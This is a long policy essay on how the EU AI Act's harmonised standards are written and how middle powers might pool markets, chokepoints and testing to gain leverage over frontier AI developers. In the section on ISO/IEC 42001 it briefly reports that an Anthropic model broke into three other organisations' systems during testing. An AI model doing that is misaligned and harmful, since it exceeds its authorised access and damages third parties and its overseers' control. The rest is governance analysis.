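When the EU's member states approved the Act in 2024, they said it could set a global standard. Its influence on foreign law is small compared with that hope. Time alone is unlikely to explain this, because Japan, Britain and South Korea considered the European approach and chose a lighter one. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* forecast a limited Brussels effect while the Act was still a proposal, before the present generation of models existed, so the result can be explained without rising AI capability.

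The AI Act's effect on frontier developers is too recent to measure. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months, and the best example of the Act's influence so far is a section on manipulation that OpenAI calls exploratory. A fair test would be whether a developer that wants to drop a safeguard in 2027 keeps it worldwide because the AI Office objects.

The EU can only have lost influence over AI if it once had more, and no earlier period is a good candidate. Comparisons with the GDPR show that Europe had more success with privacy than with AI, but the two differ in many ways besides the capability of the technology. The evidence that best fits the argument comes from California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. California wrote its law on frontier models more than a year after the EU wrote its own, and OpenAI now addresses both laws in the same document.

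## Can technical standards carry European influence?

Few governments have copied the AI Act, but the EU can also spread its rules without foreign legislation through technical standards, which are documents that set out an agreed way to make, test or manage something. Companies often follow standards in countries whose governments had no part in writing them. If the standards that companies use for AI included European requirements, those requirements could spread even if the EU lost its leverage over frontier developers.

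### How a European standard gains legal force

EU product laws usually state a goal and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. For AI, the Commission asked two private organisations to write them: CEN, which covers most subjects, and CENELEC, which covers electrical technology. Euronews reports that their members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries.

The European Commission first requested AI standards on 22 May 2023, before the AI Act passed. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced that request. The new request lists ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, and covers only high-risk systems, such as software for hiring.

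JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend meetings and comment but do not draft or vote. The public can comment on a finished draft before the national bodies vote on it, and larger countries' votes count for more.

The Commission then checks the text against the law. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Companies that follow the standard are then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, which is called the presumption of conformity. The Commission says this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that thinks such a company is breaking the law has to prove it. A company can ignore the standard, but it has to prove by other means that its system complies.

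The European Commission can also write "common specifications" itself if no suitable standard exists. It told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no plans to do so yet but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

These private organisations therefore write texts with legal effects. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose them. The European Ombudsman points out that CEN and CENELEC must also make choices that are not purely technical, such as how well safety and fundamental rights must be protected.

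### How countries vote on an international standard

ISO and IEC, the worldwide counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, have a joint subcommittee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. It started work in 2017, and the American standards institute runs its secretariat. According to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, SC 42 had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more.

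Each participating country has one vote, so Luxembourg's vote counts as much as that of the United States. A new project needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and at least five countries have to promise experts. The full draft later needs at least two-thirds of votes in favour and no more than a quarter against, not counting abstentions. If 40 countries voted, 11 could therefore block a draft. A group of EU countries that voted together could stop a text they disliked, but they could not make a developer use the text they preferred.

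European and international committees also adopt each other's work. Under an agreement that CEN and ISO signed in Vienna in 1991, one organisation can lead on a draft and both can vote on it at the same time. IEC and CENELEC have a similar agreement. For example, Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes a joint draft, ISO/IEC 24970, on how AI systems should keep logs.

Once CEN and CENELEC adopt a European standard, their members must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it. This rule also applies in seven countries outside the EU, including Britain, Switzerland and Turkey. Since 2023, however, EU law has let only the national bodies of EU and European Economic Area countries decide whether to adopt a standard that the Commission requested. Britain's national body, BSI, announced its edition of the first AI Act standard on 23 July 2026 in *Framework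 that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). British companies can ignore it unless they sell in the EU and need a way to show that they comply.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The best-known AI standard from SC 42 is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routine checks through which an organisation controls its work. An organisation that follows it must:

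- adopt an AI policy and say who is responsible for what;
- assess the risks of its AI systems and decide how to deal with them;
- assess how the systems could affect individuals and society;
- audit itself, review the results and correct what went wrong.

An annex lists 38 controls, for example on data and suppliers. The organisation has to explain which ones it uses and why it leaves out the others.

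An outside auditor can certify that the organisation does all this. The auditor checks how the organisation manages AI, not whether a particular model is safe. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, but in summer 2026 one of its models broke into three other organisations' systems during testing.

### Risk management, from the law to a certificate

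Suppose a company in Toronto sells European employers software that ranks job applicants. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the company to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them as far as it can through design, and test the software against measures chosen in advance. The Act does not set an acceptable difference in error rates between men and women, or specify how many applications the company should test the software on.

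The Commission's request requires CEN and CENELEC to cover every element of Article 9. They must treat risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and risk management as a process that continues throughout the system's life. In response, JTC 21 is writing a standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, which was still a draft in July 2026. If the final text is good, the Toronto company will be able to use it to work out what to measure and record, and how to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

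A second standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires the company to have. The system must include procedures for risk management, so EN 18286 makes somebody responsible for the work that prEN 18228 will describe. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, explains that the draft turned Article 17 into controls that an organisation can implement and audit.

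Companies that make hiring software do not need an outside certificate. They check their own work, sign a declaration that the software complies and attach the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. Makers of some systems that identify people by their faces need a certificate, valid for up to four years, from an independent body. If they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, however, they may check their own systems instead. The quality of a standard is therefore more important, because applying it can replace an outside inspection.

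The Toronto company might already have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Customers may like it, but it does not give the company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could cover Article 17 of the Act and rejected it, partly because the two texts use different concepts of risk. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives. A hiring tool that quietly rejects qualified women may harm them greatly with little effect on the company's objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 does require an assessment of effects on people, but the Commission still thought the overall aims of the two texts were too different.

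CEN and CENELEC have nevertheless adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. BSI sells it as BS EN ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) explains how companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 can map their system onto the Act's duties. A European standard gives legal protection only if the Commission cites it.

### Why standards can outlast a government's leverage

The best precedent for European influence through standards is BS 7799, an information security standard that BSI, the British standards body, published in 1995. ISO and IEC used it as the basis for ISO/IEC 27001, published in 2005, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft now hold ISO/IEC 27001 certificates for their cloud services. Companies adopted the standard because their customers asked for it, even though Britain had no company to match those three and did not threaten to exclude anyone from its market.

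Those customers put standards into contracts. A hospital that buys software may lack the staff to inspect it but can ask for a certificate. Government buyers can do the same, and an insurer that cannot judge a company's safeguards can make certification a condition of cover. The seller then has a reason to follow the standard even where no law requires it. BSI says that EN 18286 can reassure customers and lower a company's exposure to liability. But BSI sells the standard, and it is too new for anyone to know how many buyers or insurers will demand it.

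World trade law gives international standards further weight, because WTO members generally have to base their technical regulations on them where suitable ones exist. A country could therefore defend its regulation against a trade complaint more easily if it copied an SC 42 text than if it wrote its own. This can also work against the EU, because another government could ask why the EU did not consider ISO/IEC 42001 good enough. However, the WTO rule covers goods, and it is unclear how far it applies to AI supplied as an online service.

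A standard is also hard for one government to remove. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, but withdrawing an ISO standard takes a committee decision, and companies that have trained their staff and paid their auditors will want to keep it.

None of this requires a frontier developer at home, but the text that spreads may not be the European one. EN 18286 has "for EU AI Act regulatory purposes" in its title, and a company that sells only in Brazil or India has little reason to choose it over ISO/IEC 42001. The EU would have more influence if SC 42 adopted parts of the European text in a later international standard. In August 2026 CEN-CENELEC announced that JTC 21 had strengthened its engagement with China on AI standards at a conference in Shanghai. This could help European ideas reach SC 42, but such talks do not mean that China will adopt them.

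### Who writes the drafts?

National standards bodies, not governments, cast countries' votes in standards committees. Most of these bodies are private or semi-private, and the experts on their committees often work for companies. An American developer with offices in Berlin, Dublin and Paris can send employees to the German, Irish and French bodies. Smaller countries have a say because each country has a vote, but companies can help decide how those countries vote.

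BS 7799 drew heavily on an internal security manual from the oil company Shell. Companies have the experience needed to write useful standards, and the Commission defends their central role on these grounds. It adds that companies are the main users of the standards.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI. The Commission replied that, according to a questionnaire launched in March 2025, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. That figure doesn't rule out corporate dominance, because an "independent" may be a consultant with a technology company as a client, and a head count doesn't show who writes most of the text. Outsiders can't check either claim, because the committee's online platform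 shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

The organisations that represent other interests have limited means. The EU gives the four official organisations for small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment a total of about €4.2 million a year for work on standards in every field. They do have some influence. The small-business organisation leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management, and the consumer organisation, ANEC, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

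European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho was still concerned after the inquiry. On 27 November 2026, she asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Why are the European standards late?

CEN and CENELEC were originally supposed to finish their standards work in 2025. That April, they told Euronews it would extend into 2026. In June, the Commission issued its new request with a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later.

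The delay was partly due to the subject, which the Commission called technically complex and novel. Writing standards by consensus among many countries is slow even when the subject is familiar. Problems with the drafts also contributed. A dozen officials reviewed all of them in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a new target of the last quarter of 2026 and asked for a small expert group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. If they are right, the faster process also weakens one of companies' main reasons to trust the resulting standards.

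CEN and CENELEC approved the first standard for the EU AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management systems, in June 2026 and published it in July. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was almost 41 months after the first request for standards. Most of the other main texts on Portail Qualité's July list were drafts.

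| Subject | Article of the AI Act | Main text | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Quality of datasets | 10 | prEN 18284 | Draft |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Draft |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Published; cited in October |
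| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | Draft |

The delay was one reason the European Union gave for amending the Act in July, when it postponed the high-risk rules. If CEN and CENELEC publish the remaining standards by the end of the year and the Commission again needs three months to cite them, companies will have about eight months to prepare before the first high-risk rules apply in December 2027. The Commission's request for the standards expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may need to extend or replace it if the drafts are delayed further.

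None of this depends on how capable AI is. A similar committee would probably also be late if the leading developers were European.

### Is there a standard for frontier models?

The AI Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, which the Commission shall request "as applicable" (Springlex, *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). But the Commission's 2025 request leaves these models out, and there is no public sign of a separate request. In its guidance, the Commission describes the standards under development as standards for high-risk systems and refers developers of general-purpose models to the Code of Practice, which does not give them a presumption of conformity.

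JTC 21's main projects in July 2026 did not include a standard for general-purpose models either. SC 42 came closer, as it was working on guidance about the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and on a series of standards for testing AI. However, guidance only gives advice and sets no requirements for developers to meet.

If the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models in January 2027 and it took as long as EN 18286 did, the citation would come in mid-2030. Anthropic released two versions of Mythos ten weeks apart in 2026. A standard that named particular tests would probably be out of date before developers could use it.

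Frontier models are also hard to write standards for because much of their testing is still experimental. The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC to reflect the "state of the art", which its request defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily research that is still experimental. The Commission will check whether the tests in a standard are reproducible and give objectively verifiable results. A test of whether a system keeps logs can meet that requirement much more easily than a search for dangerous abilities, because two teams searching the same model can get different results.

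The methods come mainly from developers and a few specialist organisations, such as AISI and METR. A standards committee would have to rely on these people or wait for them to publish. This supports the premise that outsiders know less, but AISI is an exception to the claim that only countries with frontier developers can shape the methods. In 2024 it released Inspect, its software for testing models, free for anyone to use, and METR and other organisations adopted it. Britain needed programmers who could build something other testers wanted, rather than a vote in SC 42 or a presumption of conformity.

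Formal standards may do better with subjects that change less from one model to the next. SC 42 is drafting a standard, ISO/IEC 25870, on the data an AI incident report should contain. The committee can agree on that list without knowing what the next model will be able to do. If Australia, California and the EU all asked for the same data, a developer could send the same report to all three, and officials could compare incidents across borders.

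## Can middle powers together gain the leverage that each lacks?

A middle power is a state, other than the two leading AI states, the United States and China, that has real economic or diplomatic weight. A developer can give up the Canadian or South Korean market more easily than the EU's, and even the EU has trouble using its leverage when the US government intervenes. Middle powers could pool their markets and their control over parts of the supply chain that AI developers depend on.

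### What would a larger market change?

Negele and colleagues put the EU's economy at about 17 per cent of world output. The economies of Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and India together are about four-fifths as large as the EU's. If these five countries bought as much frontier AI as the EU relative to the size of their economies, a developer that earned 10 per cent of its revenue in the EU would earn about 18 per cent in a coalition of the EU and the five.

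That could change whether a developer stays. The hypothetical company from the revenue discussion, with €40 billion of worldwide sales and a 40 per cent margin, left Europe when the EU's share fell to 3 per cent. Adding the five other markets raises the share to 5.4 per cent.

| € million a year | EU alone | Six members, one set of rules, one fine | Six members, six separate fines |
|---|---|---|---|
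| Profit at stake | 480 | 864 | 864 |
| Cost of complying | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Cost of delay | 60 | 108 | 108 |
| Expected fines | 300 | 300 | 1,800 |
| The company's choice | Leaves | Stays | Leaves |

The company stays only if the members act as one regulator. If each member calculates its own fine from worldwide turnover, as the EU does, the total fines grow faster than the combined market as members join, and the company has more reason to leave. The members' laws could still differ. The Bennett School (2026) at the University of Cambridge suggests "functional equivalence", in which countries use different rules to achieve the same level of security and accountability. The members would still have to agree on who may punish a company, and for what.

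A company that earns 15 per cent of its revenue in the EU would stay even without the coalition. But the coalition's members could ask for more, because the company would make bigger concessions to keep selling to all of them.

Even a very large coalition would matter less to a developer than its home market. Anthropic made about a third of its 2025 sales outside the United States, so its foreign customers together brought in about half as much as its American ones. Combining their markets would help middle powers bargain with a developer that is free to accept their terms, but it would not let the developer disobey an American order.

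### Why would a member leave?

A country may leave a coalition that it wants to succeed. If the coalition persuades developers to make their models safer everywhere, every country benefits, including those that took no part. Let V be the value of that success to a country, d the amount by which its membership raises the chance of success, and L its loss if it stays and the dispute cuts it off from the best models. The country stays only if

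dV > L

Suppose the coalition's success is worth €5 billion to Canada, and Canadian membership raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points. Staying in the coalition is then worth €100 million to Canada, about 0.005 per cent of its yearly output. If Washington offers Canada a separate deal for uninterrupted access, Canada should accept if a cut-off would cost it more than €100 million. The other small members face similar calculations, so the coalition could collapse even though all of them would prefer it to succeed.

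The June 2026 export order prompted the G7's "trusted partners" idea, which could become such an offer. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that it would exempt a limited number of partners from the American ban. The limit gives each country a reason to negotiate early and alone, as Britain did when it lobbied for its own exemption. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported in August that the administration had still not published its list of trusted partners. This secrecy makes it harder for allies to see who has made a separate deal.

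Some governments may not want to join a coalition. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that for many middle powers the most coherent strategy is to commit to either the United States or China in return for guaranteed access, lower costs and security.

Several EU countries moved ahead on their own with Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains, putting pressure on Brussels to join for the whole bloc, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. Australia, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain had joined before the EU, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US 'Pax silica' initiative* (2026). France and others asked whether the initiative could limit the EU's freedom to regulate, while Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted to join and thought the EU should act together. The Commission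 confirmed that the declaration was not legally binding, and its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the signature on 25 June.

Washington may now demand that its AI partners stay out of competing initiatives. Fortune's *The US government wants allies to pick a side* (2026) says that Reuters reported in August on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI, including Japan, Australia and South Korea. The draft says they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. The immediate target was a rival Chinese organisation, and Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both that organisation and Pax Silica (Taipei Times, 2026). But Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the draft never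 names China and that its wording is broad enough to cover a coalition of American allies.

Brookings proposes to hold a coalition together by having members share computing power, models and public contracts, and lose access to them if they stop contributing. This adds the value of the shared goods to the left side of the inequality. The arrangement would work best for small countries, which gain most from sharing and would otherwise have the least reason to stay.

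### Which chokepoints could they use?

Middle powers also supply things that American developers need. The table sets out five of them.

| Input | Main suppliers | How soon developers would feel a cut | How Washington could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print chips | ASML in the Netherlands, with optics from Zeiss in Germany | A year or more for new machines; perhaps weeks for repairs | Withhold American parts |
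| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea; Micron in the United States | Weeks or months, as stocks run out | Withhold chip-making equipment; support Micron |
| Transformers and gas turbines | Siemens Energy in Germany, Hitachi and Mitsubishi in Japan; GE Vernova in the United States | Months or years, mostly at new data centres | Impose tariffs; direct the output of factories on American soil |
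| Uranium | Kazakhstan, Canada, Namibia and Australia | A year or more, since reactors refuel every 18 to 24 months | Use stocks, buy elsewhere, reopen mines |
| Data-centre capacity | Countries that host the buildings | At once | Control the chips and the companies that own the models |

ASML looks like the strongest source of leverage. It is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip, and nearly every advanced AI chip depends on them. The laser alone has 457,329 parts, and Negele and colleagues note that Nikon and Canon spent billions trying to build their own extreme-ultraviolet machines and failed.

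But ASML also depends on the United States. Its light sources come from Cymer, its Californian subsidiary, and it has a large American workforce. The foreign direct product rule also applies American law to many goods made abroad with American technology. If the Dutch government withheld machines to pressure Washington, Washington could block Cymer's exports, and ASML could not finish machines for anyone. A Dutch embargo would also hurt Taiwan first, because TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors there. Negele and colleagues describe the result as a kind of mutual deterrence, strengthened by Europe's reliance on American security, cloud services and energy.

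The Commission could not order such an embargo anyway. Export licences are mainly a national matter, so the decision would fall to the Dutch government, and the Netherlands would lose the sales. A coalition that wanted to use ASML as leverage would have to compensate the Dutch for taking a loss that benefits everybody else.

A halt to memory exports would hurt developers sooner, because AI chips are of little use without memory. It would hurt South Korea quickly too. Its two memory producers earn much of their profit from American customers and use American equipment, and American troops help defend the country against North Korea.

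An earlier dispute over chips shows how such pressure can fade. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals that Samsung and SK Hynix needed. The factories kept running while South Korea found other suppliers and made more of the chemicals itself, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. Japan and South Korea would have to trust each other in a middle-power coalition, but *Middle power AI agency* notes that they have unresolved concerns about trust and technology transfer.

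Uranium and power equipment are poor tools for influencing AI. Nuclear plants generate about a fifth of American electricity, most of it for homes, offices and factories, so if Canada threatened to withhold uranium, it would be threatening the whole country over the conduct of a few companies. A shortage of transformers would slow new data centres but leave existing ones running.

All of these threatened cutoffs would work slowly. The June ban lasted 18 days and the September restrictions on Britain's AISI about six weeks, too short for a halt in supplies of new lithography machines or uranium to affect anyone's models. The threat itself can work sooner, since investors would sell shares in chip companies on the day it was announced, but it has to be believable. Nobody would believe that the Netherlands would cripple its most valuable company because a developer filed a report late. Chokepoints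 might help middle powers resist a long American ban, but using them to enforce an ordinary rule would be far too drastic.

Analysts disagree about whether middle powers should threaten to withhold what they supply. *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), proposes that Europe use what it controls as a bargaining tool, for example by requiring companies to sign the Code of Practice before they can use European data or factories. Brookings warns that using supplies as leverage would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid, and would rather make the mutual dependence more visible. Brookings has the better argument about lithography machines, because the United States can retaliate in kind. ECFR's proposal about data is more promising, because withholding data hurts Europe less and requires no American parts.

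Any bottleneck can also disappear. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* warns that the United States will rebuild industrial capacity at home unless allied factories become much better at working with AI. As a fallback, it describes an allied frontier model that would cost an estimated $500 billion over four years. A coalition that built one would have its own frontier developer, but its likely members have committed far less money than that.

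#### Hosting American models

Data centres are the only chokepoint that Europe could use within hours, and AI developers badly want more data centres. Shamir reports, for example, that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent computing power from xAI, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month through 2029.

A government that hosts an American company's model can shut down or seize the computers it runs on, but it can't guarantee its own access to the model. If the model ran in Finland, American law would still bind its owner, so Washington could order the company to refuse European customers and keep using the Finnish computers to serve Americans. Finland could then cut off the electricity or seize the chips, but it could not make the model available to Europeans, because the company controls the software.

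The leverage a coalition of middle powers would gain from being able to shut off AI computing depends on how much it hosts. American companies could probably absorb the loss of Europe's 5 per cent of the world's AI computing. If the coalition hosted 20 per cent, a shutdown during a shortage would be very expensive for them. But the EU does not expect its first "gigafactories", large public-private computing centres, to operate until about mid-2028. The whole programme is worth about €30 billion, while Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026.

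### What have existing coalitions done?

The most powerful coalition of middle powers is the EU. Its 27 members would each have little influence over OpenAI alone, but together they have one law and one enforcer for frontier models. No member can opt out of the AI Act in return for better access, so the US government cannot easily win members over one at a time. Wider groupings have no common law or enforcer, and their members are free to make separate deals.

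Ten governments cooperate on testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government announced the new name in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* in December 2025, when Britain also became the coordinator.

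The network has done useful technical work, much of it led by middle powers. Singapore, Japan and Britain led a joint exercise testing whether models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). They led another on AI agents, covering fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information (Australia's Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside testers. The guidance covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out everything a model can do (AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

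Shared guidance can narrow the knowledge gap between developers and regulators, because it gives small institutes methods that they could not have developed alone. But it doesn't oblige any developer to provide a model. US membership also makes the network an unlikely place to organise against American restrictions. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US government said that its centre, CAISI, would use the network to advocate American interests and promote practices that "reflect American values". When AISI lost access to new models in September, Britain's AI minister won it back by lobbying the US government directly.

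#### The G7 at Evian

The G7 summit in June was a good opportunity for joint pressure, because the leaders met three days after the export order and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that sharing the best models was in everyone's "mutual interest", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). She also mentioned the two sides' "complementary strengths", implying that Europe had something to offer.

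The G7 leaders' economic statement made no promise about access. It asked finance ministers and central banks to study the opportunities and risks of frontier AI, and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to each other. It also called on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but that passage was about energy. The leaders were still discussing the trusted-partners scheme on the summit's last day, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

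*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) gives the summit more credit. The leaders also agreed to share data and impartial evaluations, and to develop common standards for assessing AI models. If they follow through, European officials could learn more about American models. But there is no public evidence that pressure from allies ended the June ban.

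#### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a broader agreement. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four parts:

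- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which might persuade governments without their own testers to take part.

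The AI Act already requires incident reports and risk assessments for the most capable models, so the EU could accept much of the compact without changing its law. The United States would be harder to persuade, because Trump has already spoken against global AI rules. Since the G20 works by consensus, Britain may have to choose between a vague text that Washington will sign and a stricter one for willing countries. Canada and its partners chose the stricter option for landmines.

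Burnham's timetable weakens Britain's position. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Another government that stalls the agreement can therefore also stall British legislation. If Britain passed a testing law first, it could offer other countries rules that already worked, and would still have those rules to enforce if the talks failed.

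### Joint rules, joint testing and joint purchasing

*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), recommends that the EU form a "countermodel" with Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore and similar countries. The alternative it considers is for the EU to become a "digital empire" like the United States and China, with its own champions and strong state direction. It argues that Europe is too far behind in research, chips and software to build an empire, and that no EU institution could direct industry as Washington or Beijing can.

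According to CERRE, the other countries avoided strict laws mainly because they lacked power over foreign developers, and because rules that reached only small domestic firms would disadvantage those firms further. The EU could add the power they lack, through competition law and the Digital Markets Act as well as the AI Act. CERRE also wants the partners to promote open models and more competition, so that AI becomes a cheap input that many companies can supply.

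Competition would make it easier to replace a developer that left. It would help less with dangerous models, because a regulator that already struggles to supervise three leading developers would find it harder to supervise thirty. CERRE also expects the coalition to settle on low to moderate state control, so the EU might gain partners by asking less of developers. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project. Both sell other companies' models through their cloud services and would benefit from a wider choice of suppliers. CERRE states that neither company is responsible for the project's contents.

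Joint testing is a more modest idea and could start sooner. If three institutes each need three weeks with a model, the developer waits nine weeks when they test it one after another, but only three when they appoint one institute to test for all of them. Joint testing also requires fewer copies of the model, which leaves fewer places to steal it from. The institute could share its conclusions but withhold dangerous details about weapons or hacking, as Canada's AI safety institute recommends in a paper for the network.

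The EU and Britain could combine the AI Office's legal powers with AISI's skill, since the Commission could in principle appoint British specialists as its independent experts. The US government might object, but obstructing a legal inspection would be harder to justify than asking a company to delay a voluntary one.

Governments can also use their purchasing power. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, according to Brookings. Spending 1 per cent of that on frontier AI would amount to €20 billion, not far below what Anthropic would earn outside the United States in a year at October's pace. Buyers could require suppliers to undergo testing by a member's institute, report incidents promptly and guarantee continued service. An American export order would probably excuse a supplier from the service guarantee, but not from testing or incident reporting.

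Brookings, by contrast, would use this money to make Europe, Japan and South Korea less dependent on American and Chinese companies. It wants governments to commit part of their purchasing to suppliers from those places, mainly for robots and critical infrastructure. World trade rules limit such favouritism but make exceptions for security. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would let public buyers consider more than price, but Brookings doubts that the current draft would change many decisions.

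Two European projects suggest what a coalition of middle powers needs. Airbus had a company responsible for building aircraft and customers who placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a plan for a shared European cloud, spent years on standards and pilot projects and never produced a rival to the American providers. The network of AI institutes has so far been more like Gaia-X, since its guidance explains how to test a model but does not commit any government to refuse one that fails.
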